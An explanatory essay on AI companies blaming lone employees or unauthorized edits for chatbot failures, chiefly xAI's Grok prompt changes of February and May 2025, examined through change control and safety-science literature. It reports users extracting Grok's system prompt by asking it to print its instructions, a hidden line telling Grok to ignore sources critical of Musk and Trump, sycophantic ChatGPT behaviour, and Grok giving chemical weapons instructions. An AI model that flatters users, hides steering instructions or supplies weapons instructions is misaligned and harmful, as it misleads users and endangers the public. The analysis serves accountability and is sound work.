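# Blaming individual employees or unauthorized changes for AI safety lapses

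## What it means to blame one person or one edit

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, kept telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they asked. The next day, xAI wrote in a statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt and had bypassed the company's code review to do it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprinted the statement.

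Other AI companies have since explained failures in similar terms. In the simplest version, the one-person explanation, a company attributes a failure to the act or mistake of a single employee. In a similar version, it blames an unauthorized change, meaning an edit to a live system made without the approval the company's own rules require. Either explanation can serve as an excuse, because the company did not intend what happened, but it can also amount to an admission that the company's controls let one person alter a product used by millions. Judging which it is takes some knowledge of how an edit normally reaches the public and what checks it must pass.

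### The system prompt

Somebody at xAI altered a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot ahead of every user message. These instructions set the chatbot's tone, its limits and sometimes its position on contested subjects, and they apply for the whole conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) ranks them first in priority, above anything the user types. In the paper's example, a system prompt forbids copyrighted content, a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, and the model refuses. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, so users rarely see them and cannot easily tell whether a strange answer comes from the model itself or from a line someone recently added.

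A system prompt is ordinary text, so an edit to it can take effect almost at once, whereas retraining a model is slow. An employee can therefore put a bad idea into effect as quickly as a good one. OpenAI relied on this speed in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem, while the return to the previous model began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

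### From an engineer's screen to the public

Change control means the rules and technical barriers that determine who can alter a live system, whose approval they need, and what record they must keep. At a careful company, an edit to a system prompt passes through several of these controls before it goes live.

An engineer drafts new wording for a prompt and tries it on test questions, which catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault that such testing missed. In April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Nobody broke a rule in adding the line, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While looking into users' complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of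 tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One of those tests showed that the new line lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author checks a proposed change before it goes live. Most of Google's source code needs approval from at least one engineer besides the author, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. A reviewer can catch a slip or wording that made sense only to the person who wrote it, but can miss faults too. In March 2026 Anthropic released a bug that kept wiping Claude Code's record of its own reasoning, even though it had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test.

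A company can have a written rule that every prompt change needs approval and still leave dozens of people technically able to publish one without it. To force an engineer to wait for the reviewer, the company needs a barrier, meaning software that refuses the change until it is approved. On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, an administrator can require reviews for a chosen branch (a line of versions, often the one that feeds the live product). A collaborator who then tries to merge an unapproved edit gets an error message. But according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, these restrictions don't apply to administrators unless someone turns that on separately. A company can therefore truthfully say that it requires review even if every administrator can skip it.

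Under the default policy, Borg, the system that runs Google's services, will not start a job whose code or configuration has skipped review, even if the person starting it has the authority to deploy. Covering configuration matters because a system prompt is closer to a setting than to a program. Loosening the policy also requires a review. Services that handle no sensitive data can run under weaker policies, and in an emergency a developer can override the block with a special flag. The developer must then submit a justification, and the system keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service.

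After approving an edit, a company can release it to a small share of users first, which limits how many people a bad change can reach and lets staff see its effects. OpenAI did this with its flattering update. The small group seemed to like the new version, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. No test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy, the field's word for this kind of flattery, so a staged release had little chance of stopping the update.

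The remaining steps prevent less, but they determine how long the damage lasts and whether anyone can explain it afterwards. A log records who made each change and who approved it. Google can trace a running program back to its source, and its default policy is to keep that source for at least 18 months. Monitoring catches bad changes that are already live. Google compares running jobs with their policies at least once a day, and OpenAI's staff watched user feedback for the two days after their launch. Reversing the change ends the episode, and a prompt edit is quick to undo once somebody has found it. Finding it can take a while, though. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems its users were reporting.

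### Three checks and one employee

A calculation shows why the difference between a rule and a barrier matters so much. Suppose a company puts every change through three checks, and each check misses one bad change in ten. If the misses are independent, a bad change has a 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand, chance of getting past all three.

Access permissions are the settings that decide what a person or a software agent can do in a system. If one employee's permissions let them switch off all three checks, the chance that their bad change gets through is 100%.

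Real companies fall somewhere between these cases. If one bad change in a hundred bypasses the checks, then out of 1,000 bad changes, ten go live that way and about one of the other 990 gets through the checks, for a total of about eleven. A fourth check of the same quality would usually catch the one that got through, but none of the ten that bypassed the checks. Closing the bypass would reduce the total to about one. A company that responds to a bypass by adding reviewers instead of closing it is therefore misdirecting its effort.

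The figure of one in a thousand is also too low, because it assumes that the checks fail independently. If all three miss the same one bad change in ten, they catch no more than one check would, and a hundred bad changes in a thousand go live. OpenAI's launch in 2025 was closer to this case than to the independent one, because the model passed several tests, none of which covered the problem it had.

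### Three explanations and two ways to read them

When a company blames a person, such as a new hire, a contractor or a well-meaning engineer, it is claiming that the fault lay in that individual's judgment and that retraining or dismissing them removes it. The same account can also be read as an admission that the company gave this person the access and let a change go live without anyone else's approval. Blaming a junior employee can make matters worse for the company, because if that employee could make the change alone, presumably so could anyone else with the same permissions.

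Other statements report an unauthorized change without identifying who made it. They excuse the company on the grounds that the edit broke its rules, so the chatbot's output did not represent its views. But a company that gives no hint of who made the edit either knows and will not say, or does not know because its logs have failed. There are good reasons to withhold a name, such as protecting an employee from harassment, but they do not justify withholding the person's role or the gap in the approval process. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI gave neither names nor technical details in May 2025.

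A process bypass means making a change live without passing an existing check. Companies mention the check because it makes them look careful. On the question of control, though, this is the most damaging of the three accounts, because the company concedes that no barrier enforced the check or that the barrier could be bypassed. It is much less clear what the bypass shows about the employee. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* lists a developer who deploys a test version by accident, someone in a hurry who skips the tests, and an insider who plants cryptocurrency mining software. A bypass doesn't by itself prove that a company is badly run either, since Google deliberately keeps an emergency route. That judgment depends largely on whether using the route set off an alarm.

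The three accounts often come mixed, and xAI's statement combined an unauthorized change with a bypass. In all of them the excuse concerns what the company wanted and the admission concerns what it was able to prevent, so both can be true together. They do not stand on equal footing, however. The excuse works only if outsiders believe the company, and they can seldom check, because a company whose managers had ordered the edit could publish the same statement word for word. The admission needs no such trust. It follows from the company's own account, even for a reader who accepts every word of it. (Whether a court would accept the excuse is a separate matter.)

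### The person approach and the system approach

Researchers who study accidents in hospitals, aircraft and power stations were debating whether to blame individuals long before chatbots existed. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article by the psychologist James Reason, is the usual starting point and contrasts two views of error. The person approach attributes the errors of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness. Its remedies are retraining, discipline, more written procedures, and "naming, blaming, and shaming". The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organizations. It treats errors as consequences of the conditions in which people work, and investigators who follow it ask how and why the defenses failed.

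Reason pictured those defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm comes when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and violations by people working directly with the system. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as understaffing, an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Designers and managers create these conditions through their decisions, and they can go unnoticed for years. At Chernobyl the operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another, and someone taking the person approach would look no further for a cause. Reason held that virtually all such acts have earlier causes higher up in the organization. In his terms, an unapproved prompt edit is an active failure, and the permission that let one person publish it is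 a latent condition.

Reason argued that the person approach survives because blaming an individual is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, because it suits managers to separate a person's unsafe act from the institution's responsibility, and because, in Britain at least, it was legally more convenient. But the organization does not learn when it blames the individual. Mishaps tend to recur in patterns, and the same circumstances can provoke the same error in different people. Reason also cited a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless.

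The failure of Knight Capital's trading software in 2012 shows how differently the two approaches can treat the same facts. Knight, an American brokerage firm, was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician did not copy it to one of them. On the morning of August 1, the firm's software sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), looked beyond the technician's mistake. It found that no second technician had reviewed the installation and that no written procedure required a review, according to the passage of its order quoted in jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. Nearly 100 automated emails had identified the error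 before the market opened, but Knight did not act on them. The firm also had no control that would halt the system when it malfunctioned, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes. The SEC also found that Knight had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents, without adequately considering their root causes.

Some engineers think that even a list of missing controls explains too little. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objects that such a list focuses on what did not happen, rather than on why people's actions made sense to them at the time, when they were told both to ship quickly and to get every detail right. This objection is sound for an engineer who wants to prevent the next accident, but an outsider who wants to know how well a company controls its product can still learn something from the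 lack of a second reviewer.

Software companies have made the system approach routine through blameless reviews, in which reviewers ask why the system let an error through instead of looking for a culprit. Google's *Postmortem Culture* tells reviewers to look for contributing causes, conditions that helped a failure happen without immediately triggering it, and to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The practical reason is that people who expect punishment hide problems. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer reversed it at once and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting.

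A public explanation that blames one person is nearly the opposite of a blameless postmortem, even if it leaves out the name.LIkewise, "an unauthorized modification" identifies no one and doesn't explain what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic also identified no one in their accounts of their faulty releases, but they went through the checks and explained what each one missed.

Critics of the system approach mainly reply that some people really do behave badly. Reason himself allowed that some unsafe acts are egregious. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, Wachter and Pronovost (2009) proposed penalties for doctors who repeatedly ignore the well-known standard for cleaning their hands, mostly suspension of their right to practice in the hospital. *Disturbing the Doxa of Patient Safety* disputes the premise that nobody errs willingly, and adds that talk of "the system"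 can hide the power of managers. The Swiss cheese model has a related limit because it directs attention to randomness and away from deliberate action, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes. An employee who can switch off three checks can get past them all without the chance alignment of weaknesses that the model describes.

Deciding whether a person is fairly to blame is harder than either camp tends to suggest. Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, drew on 664 hours of observation and interviews with 126 people in five hospitals, three in England and two in Africa. They found that the person closest to a bad outcome was rarely its sole cause but usually played more than a negligible part. They argue that people can answer for a standard only if they know of it, are responsible for meeting it, and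 have the freedom and resources to comply. Hospital staff often did not meet these conditions. The English hospitals had so many policies, and changed them so often, that workers said they could not keep up. By this test, an engineer who skips review at a company where everybody skips it on busy nights is in a different position from one who disables a check that everyone else respects.

The critics are right about what an individual may deserve, but their point does much less to excuse the company. Google built its deployment check to guard against insider risk, and the check works the same way whether an employee is malicious, has made a mistake, or has had a password stolen. Change control exists partly to withstand reckless or hostile employees. *‘Bad apples’* (2013) similarly argues that finding the small number of doctors who cause repeated harm, and stepping in, is part of the system's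 job.

### Five questions

A company's statement seldom settles which reading fits better. The answers to five questions usually get closer.

1. Who could make the change? What counts is how many people had the access permissions, which may be far more than the number whom the policy allowed to use them.
2. Who had to approve it, and did software enforce the approval or only a written rule?
3. Who noticed? If users or journalists found the problem before the company's own staff did, the monitoring was weak, whatever the truth about the culprit.
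4. Who investigated? A company that investigates itself also chooses what to publish. An outside investigator with legal powers can demand the logs.
5. What did the company change afterwards, and did it keep the change? Promises come easily in the week of an embarrassment, and the next incident is often the first real evidence of whether anyone carried them out.

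## Grok, February 2025: a new employee is blamed

xAI's statement of May 2025 was not its first explanation of this kind. Three months earlier its head of engineering had blamed a single employee for an edit to Grok's prompt, and on that occasion he also described the employee.

xAI introduced a new model, Grok 3, on Monday, February 17, 2025, and Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". Within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed the company. When they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok put Donald Trump first, and in other conversations it called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). xAI stopped the death penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt.

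### How users found the line

That weekend, users asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and then checked how it had reached its answer. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025) describes one user who told Grok to print all its instructions. Others turned on the "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning. Users found the same instruction both ways: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An X user called Wyatt Walls posted it on February 23, in a message that the Latin Times reproduced, and identified it as part of the prompt that returns search results.

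The line therefore affected which sources Grok used more than what it could say. Grok searches the web and X before it answers, and the line told it to disregard any source that made this accusation. The model could still draw on its training, which may be why the line worked badly. In an exchange quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title.

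A chatbot's description of its own instructions is usually weak evidence, because models invent things, but in this case the company confirmed it. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that its reporter reproduced the behavior once, but that Grok was naming Trump again by the time the article was published on Sunday morning. By 2:15 that afternoon, Pacific time, TechCrunch had added comments from Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, who said that the company had reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. The discovery, reversal and explanation all came within a weekend. The evidence for the speed of the reversal is mostly Babuschkin's word, since TechCrunch reproduced the behavior only once. None of the press reports says when the line went live, so it is unclear how long Grok had been following it.

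### Whether anyone reviewed the edit

Babuschkin gave his account in several replies to critics on X. The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread misinformation* printed the longest. In it, he told a user not to make too much of an employee who had pushed a change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and said the employee had thought it would help. In other replies, he called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said he wished the employee had talked to him first.

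Taken at face value, this account means one person could change a public chatbot's instructions without anyone else's approval. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Another user, Chet Long, insisted that they could not and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. VentureBeat gives no indication that Long had inside knowledge.

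According to Jackson, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which complicates the story. The Decoder similarly reports that the edit got through review before a larger update went live. Both paraphrase his post without quoting it, though the exact wording matters here.

The two versions can be reconciled, but doing so weakens the explanation that one person was at fault. Engineers use "push" both for sending an edit to the team's shared code, where it may wait for a reviewer, and for putting it live. Perhaps the employee wrote the line without consulting anyone and submitted it with many other edits, and a reviewer approved the whole batch without noticing the line. In that case at least two people failed. "Without asking anyone" would also be misleading, since submitting an edit for review is a way of asking.

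If Babuschkin meant that the employee published the line directly, there was no review that could have caught it, unless xAI reviewed edits only after release. Alternatively, a reviewer may have read the line and seen nothing wrong with it. It was one short instruction in plain English that named the company's owner, so nobody needed technical expertise to see what it would do.

Whichever version is right, the employee's judgment is only part of the explanation, because xAI either had no barrier or had one that failed. Much of the press repeated the simpler story, and one Fortune article gave a harsher one. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) refers to a "rogue employee", although the posts it quotes describe someone who was trying to help.

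### The former OpenAI employee

In another post on February 23, Babuschkin wrote that the person was a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Musk had cofounded OpenAI, broken with it in 2018 and later sued it, so this detail shifted some of the embarrassment onto a rival. The explanation is weak, because it is hard to see what habit from OpenAI would lead someone to protect Musk's reputation.

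Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, rejected the excuse in *Grok Grok* (2025), suggesting that the employee had absorbed xAI's culture just fine. He added that even if the excuse were true, it would mean that xAI let newcomers who did not understand its culture deploy a new system prompt on their own. Another commentator, Dean Ball, had asked readers to imagine finding an order in OpenAI's system prompt not to criticize Sam Altman or Joe Biden. Mowshowitz asked whether they would have accepted the explanation that a former Google employee had added it alone.

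Others objected to how Babuschkin had treated a colleague. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused xAI's management of "throwing an employee under the bus" and called it toxic behavior. Soto was not a neutral observer, since he posted the accusation with an email in which he had turned down a recruiting approach from xAI because he objected to Musk, according to Al-Sibai in *Elon Musk's AI Company Tried to Recruit an OpenAI Engineer*.

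Babuschkin's other replies were gentler than the charge suggests. In one that Jackson quotes, he wrote, "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes," though Jackson does not say whether this was a reply to Soto. Babuschkin also never named the employee. But colleagues could probably have identified a recent arrival from OpenAI easily. Their head of engineering had discussed a coworker's mistake in public, which is a poor way to encourage others to admit theirs.

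### Whether Musk was involved

Babuschkin also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point". No public evidence confirms or contradicts this. Some reporters were openly doubtful. In *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources Saying He Spread Misinformation*, for example, Al-Sibai prefaced a comment on the company's hypocrisy with "Whether or not you believe that excuse".

The motive Babuschkin described is at least plausible. He wrote that the employee had seen the negative posts on X. xAI had just dealt with one embarrassing answer by adding a line to the prompt, and an employee who had watched that happen could easily have concluded that another line would fix the next one. But the two edits differed in kind. Under the death penalty line, Grok was not allowed, as an AI, to make that choice about anyone, while the misinformation line protected two named men, Trump and Musk. Trump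 was president, and Musk owned xAI and was leading the Department of Government Efficiency, a new federal agency. Walls warned that because both men were in government, the line might raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government interference.

The edit was clumsy, because Grok would recite its prompt to almost anyone who asked, and Mowshowitz thought discovery was certain. This is some evidence against a carefully planned policy, but it doesn't show whether an employee acted independently or followed a rushed order. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that Musk or another leader had demanded an immediate fix when no good one was available, but the only evidence he offered was Musk's management style.

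His other suggestion was "anticipatory compliance", meaning that the employee guessed what Musk would want and did it without being told. This fits Babuschkin's account of the motive. If it is right, the denial was true, but the company's culture still contributed to the change, for nearly the opposite reason to the one Babuschkin gave.

### "The system is working as it should"

Babuschkin ended his longest post by saying that, in his view, "the system is working as it should". He argued that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do. Users saw the line and complained, and xAI removed it.

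This argument has some merit. At a company that hid its prompts, the same line might have stayed in place for months. Mowshowitz, though critical, gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly when it could have tried to deny that anything had happened. Al-Sibai questioned Grok afterwards and found that the instruction was gone and Grok was again describing Musk as a frequently named source of disinformation.

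However, users caught the line after release, and nothing in Babuschkin's posts suggests that xAI's own staff or software had noticed it first. Relying on users may be tolerable when the fault is a slanted answer about Musk, but they were also finding more dangerous faults. Around the same time, Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, said that Grok had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, and he later noted that xAI had added safeguards, VentureBeat reported. If a company relies on the public to find problems of that sort, the first person to find one may not report it.

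The prompts were also less open than Babuschkin made them sound. The Decoder pointed out that the system prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only there to stop Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident. Mowshowitz partly accepted the explanation but observed that xAI could have told Grok to reveal the prompt only on request. A user who extracted the current prompt also did not learn who had written or approved each line, or when it had gone live.

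Publishing a chatbot's prompt also doesn't help users detect changes a company makes by other means. By April 13, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation and instead said the largest source was difficult to identify. The Decoder got the same answer from Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rephrasing the question, and took the consistency as a sign that xAI had changed the behavior intentionally. Its later article *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* noted that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The new answer may just have been more cautious. But a company can also change a model's answers through further training, which leaves no prompt text for users to find and post.

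### What the public record leaves open

Of the five questions to ask about such an explanation, only "Who noticed?" has a clear answer, which is users. "Who could make the change?" is partly answered. If Babuschkin's account is true, at least one recent hire could, but he did not say how many others had the same access.

xAI has not made enough public to settle who had to approve the edit or whether software enforced that approval. The log entry for the edit would probably settle both questions, and xAI could have published it without the names. It would also show whether the employee existed and acted alone, though not whether somebody had verbally asked for the change.

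There is no sign that anyone outside xAI investigated. The head of engineering, whose department was responsible for the prompt, gave the explanation on the day the story broke, which left little time for an inquiry. It is not known whether xAI dismissed the employee.

xAI then removed the line. In the posts that the press quoted, Babuschkin did not promise any new check on prompt edits, and the company announced stricter review only in May, after the next incident. By July, Babuschkin's post about leaving the prompts unprotected had disappeared from X. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the post from a screenshot and describes the original as deleted.

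## Grok, May 2025: an unauthorized change to the prompt

On May 14, 2025, less than three months after Babuschkin's posts about the new employee, a baseball podcast asked Grok on X for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave a figure and then, in the same reply, discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes another user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name and got a brief answer followed by the same subject. The Decoder reported that someone who asked about a picture of a dog also got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. This went on for several hours. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would produce an apology and then bring up South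 Africa again.

"White genocide" is the claim, popular on the far right, that white people are the victims of organized extermination. This version of the claim is about white South Africans, especially farmers. Musk was born in South Africa and had accused a political party there of promoting such a genocide. The subject was also in the news. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the first white South Africans to receive refugee status from the Trump administration were arriving in the United States that week, although the administration had suspended most other refugee admissions.

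Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that many people on X had begun asking Grok to settle their arguments. A slanted answer from Grok could therefore seem impartial.

### Grok's changing accounts of itself

When users asked Grok why it kept doing this, it wrote in one reply that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. In a thread about whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, it wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real" (Thompson, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*). The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to print what it presented as the altered prompt. The newsletter article *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* quotes Grok's version of the instruction, which included applying this view "even if the query is unrelated".

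That wording would explain the replies well, but it is weaker evidence than the line users found in February, because xAI never confirmed it. Some apparent confirmations were also circular. CNBC reproduced the behavior from several accounts and found that Grok's replies cited X posts and news articles about its malfunction as evidence that someone had adjusted it deliberately. By Thursday morning, Grok's answer to CNBC had changed to a denial that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. NDTV reported that after xAI published its explanation, Grok's replies said a "rogue employee" had changed its prompts without permission, a phrase xAI had not used.

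Two computer scientists suspected the system prompt before xAI confirmed it, and they had better reasons than Grok's word. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Grok was bringing up the topic in reply to unrelated questions, which looked to him like the result of text hastily added in front of each user's message. The content of the replies also suggests that the edit changed what Grok talked about more than what it had learned. In the Henderson reply, Grok wrote that official data treated the farm murders as part of wider crime and that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence of genocide.

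Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, though he thought a faulty round of extra training was possible. He compared the replies to those of Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its chatbot constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Specialist researchers did this by finding and amplifying the parts of the model that represented the bridge, whereas editing a prompt only requires access to the text. This makes it technically plausible that one person caused the episode, though it doesn't show that one person did.

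### The statement, clause by clause

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement on X late on Thursday, May 15. IT-Online reproduces most of it, and it is short enough to go through in order.

xAI dated the edit to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on May 14. (California is on daylight time in May, so the label is slightly wrong, and reporters took it to mean 3:15 on a Californian clock.) Such an exact time suggests that the company had a log of prompt changes, so it probably knew whose account had made the edit, even if it could not be sure who was using it. The company gave no time for the reversal. 404 Media describes the strange replies as lasting all Wednesday afternoon, which would mean that the edit was live for nearly six hours at the very least.

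xAI then wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the "Grok response bot", the account that answers when people tag it on X. The phrasing leaves out who made the change. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noticed that xAI implied an insider was responsible without calling that person an employee. Employees appear only further down, where xAI promised to stop them from changing the prompt without review. Many readers nonetheless took the statement as a one-person explanation, and the headline of *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* has xAI blaming an "unauthorized employee".

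xAI said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" but did not name the topic. This description doesn't quite match what users saw, since an instruction about how to answer a political question would not normally affect an answer about baseball. Either the line told Grok to raise the subject everywhere, or the model applied a narrower instruction far too widely, and publishing the line would have shown which. Riedl noted that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with others.

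xAI added that the change violated its "internal policies and core values". That could refer to the political content of the line or to the way somebody got it live without review. The sentence reads as though the content was the problem, in which case xAI had a rule against steering its chatbot toward a political answer, and a reviewer should have rejected the line. But the company did not publish the policy in its statement, so outsiders could not tell what it prohibited or hold later prompts to it.

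The company also said it had conducted a "thorough investigation". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) is timestamped 4:50 a.m. UTC on May 16 (9:50 p.m. on Thursday, May 15, in California), so the investigation ended less than 43 hours after the edit. That is plenty of time to read a log and question the owner of an account, but a short time to find out how many people could have made the same edit, how long the gap had existed and whether anyone had used it before. If xAI looked into these things, it did not publish what it found.

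The most damaging sentence came in the list of remedies, where xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

### What "circumvented" implies

If a review process existed and somebody got around it, xAI's software did not enforce it in every case. This could have happened in several ways, and some would reflect worse on the company than others.

The simplest explanation is that some employees could publish a prompt directly and xAI relied on them to ask for a review first. In that case the review was a custom, and those employees could easily skip it. Software may instead have enforced review but allowed an override for administrators or emergencies, which somebody used without a good reason. A person could also have faked an approval with a second account, or used a colleague's stolen password. Either of these would reflect better on xAI, because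 somebody would have had to use deception to get past a real barrier.

xAI did not say which of these it was, but its promised repair offers a hint. The company said it would make sure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". A company that promises this is conceding that at least one employee could do so before. The wording fits direct access or an override better than it fits a stolen password, although a hurried public statement is thin evidence for a technical detail.

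The bypass also seems not to have triggered an effective alarm. An alert at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time could have let staff remove the line before most Americans were awake. Instead, users were seeing the replies that afternoon. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting them first. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI did not explain how the edit initially went unnoticed. Perhaps an alert did go out and nobody acted on it, as happened with the emails at Knight Capital.

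Testing failed as well. Riedl said that if a prompt change was to blame, xAI had released it without enough testing. A few questions about sports or television would probably have caught the fault. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, written for engineers who run AI systems, recommends treating a prompt with the same care as a model, releasing changes gradually and using measurements to decide when to reverse them. Gradual release would have limited the damage even from a change that skipped review, as long as whoever skipped the review could not also skip the gradual release.

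### A second incident in three months

In May somebody again changed Grok's instructions on a political subject without proper approval. Babuschkin had attributed the earlier edit, in February, to a newcomer who had not yet absorbed the company's culture. If that was the whole problem, it should have ended once the employee learned better or left.

Identifying who made the May edit would not help xAI. If it was someone other than the person blamed in February, the power to make such an edit did not depend on one unusual recruit, and the February explanation had missed the main point. If it was the same person, xAI had left someone it had publicly blamed for one improper edit able to make another.

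An example with invented numbers shows how much a second incident should change an outsider's mind. Suppose a company with enforced review has a 2% chance of such an incident in any three months, and a company with weak controls has a 20% chance. An observer initially thinks the company's controls are ten times as likely to be sound as weak. One incident is ten times as probable under weak controls, so it brings the odds to even. A second incident, if it is independent of the first, brings them to ten to one in favor of weak controls, or about 91%. The observer could reasonably accept that one misguided employee was to blame for the first incident, but the same explanation is hard to accept for the second.

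The two incidents may not have been independent. Each edit favored Musk's reputation or a cause he had taken up, so they may have had a common origin, such as orders from above or a workplace where people try to please the owner. That would make the arithmetic less reliable, but it would give little support to the idea that an employee acted alone.

To xAI's credit, in May it acknowledged through its official account that the process had failed and announced changes to it, whereas Babuschkin had defended the system in February. The company also did not describe the person responsible, which was fairer than Babuschkin's remarks about a former OpenAI employee.

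### Three remedies

xAI's first promise was to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could read them and comment on every change. It did so almost at once. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, an article from The Verge, found that xAI and Anthropic were among the only major AI companies it checked that had made theirs public. This was a real improvement on February, when users had to coax the prompt out of Grok and could not be sure they had all of it. With a published version to compare against, a reader can see what the company has added or taken away.

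The files were less useful for understanding what had just happened. heise online found mostly technical instructions on handling users' requests and no sign of political influence, as expected given that xAI had already restored the earlier prompt. Publication also helps only while the published text matches the text Grok receives, and Willison found in July that it did not always match. A critic asked xAI for similar openness about its other ways of steering Grok, such as further training. According to The Decoder, Babuschkin replied "Good point", which did not commit xAI to providing it.

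The second promise was to add "additional checks and measures" so that employees could not change the prompt without review. Of the three promises, this one addressed the failure xAI had described, but it was also the vaguest. xAI did not say whether software would block an unapproved edit, whether the block would apply to senior staff and to Musk, or what would happen in an emergency. Until something else goes wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks prevent unreviewed changes or whether the same people could skip them.

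Finally, xAI said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed. This could have shortened the May episode, since the edit went live in the middle of the night in California. But xAI presented the team as a way to respond faster "if all other measures fail". The statement did not include the team's size or a target response time.

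### What xAI left out

Like VentureBeat, other outlets noticed how much xAI's statement omitted. PC Gamer pointed out that xAI had not said whether it would discipline anyone, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* found nothing about what had happened to the staff involved. heise online asked how an unauthorized person could have had such extensive access.

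Because the subject was so inflammatory, the company had a decent reason to withhold the employee's name, which was to protect them from harassment. That also justifies some of its silence about discipline, though it could have said that it had withdrawn someone's access without naming the person.

Privacy does not explain why xAI withheld the text of the edit. The exact line would have identified nobody, and xAI was publishing its prompts that same evening. Readers could have seen whether the line told Grok to endorse the genocide claim, merely to discuss it, or to bring it up in every conversation. They could also have judged whether it looked like a prank, a botched correction or an attempt at propaganda. Privacy does not explain why xAI withheld the method of the bypass either. A company may reasonably hide a security weakness while it is still open, but that reason no longer applies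 once the weakness is fixed.

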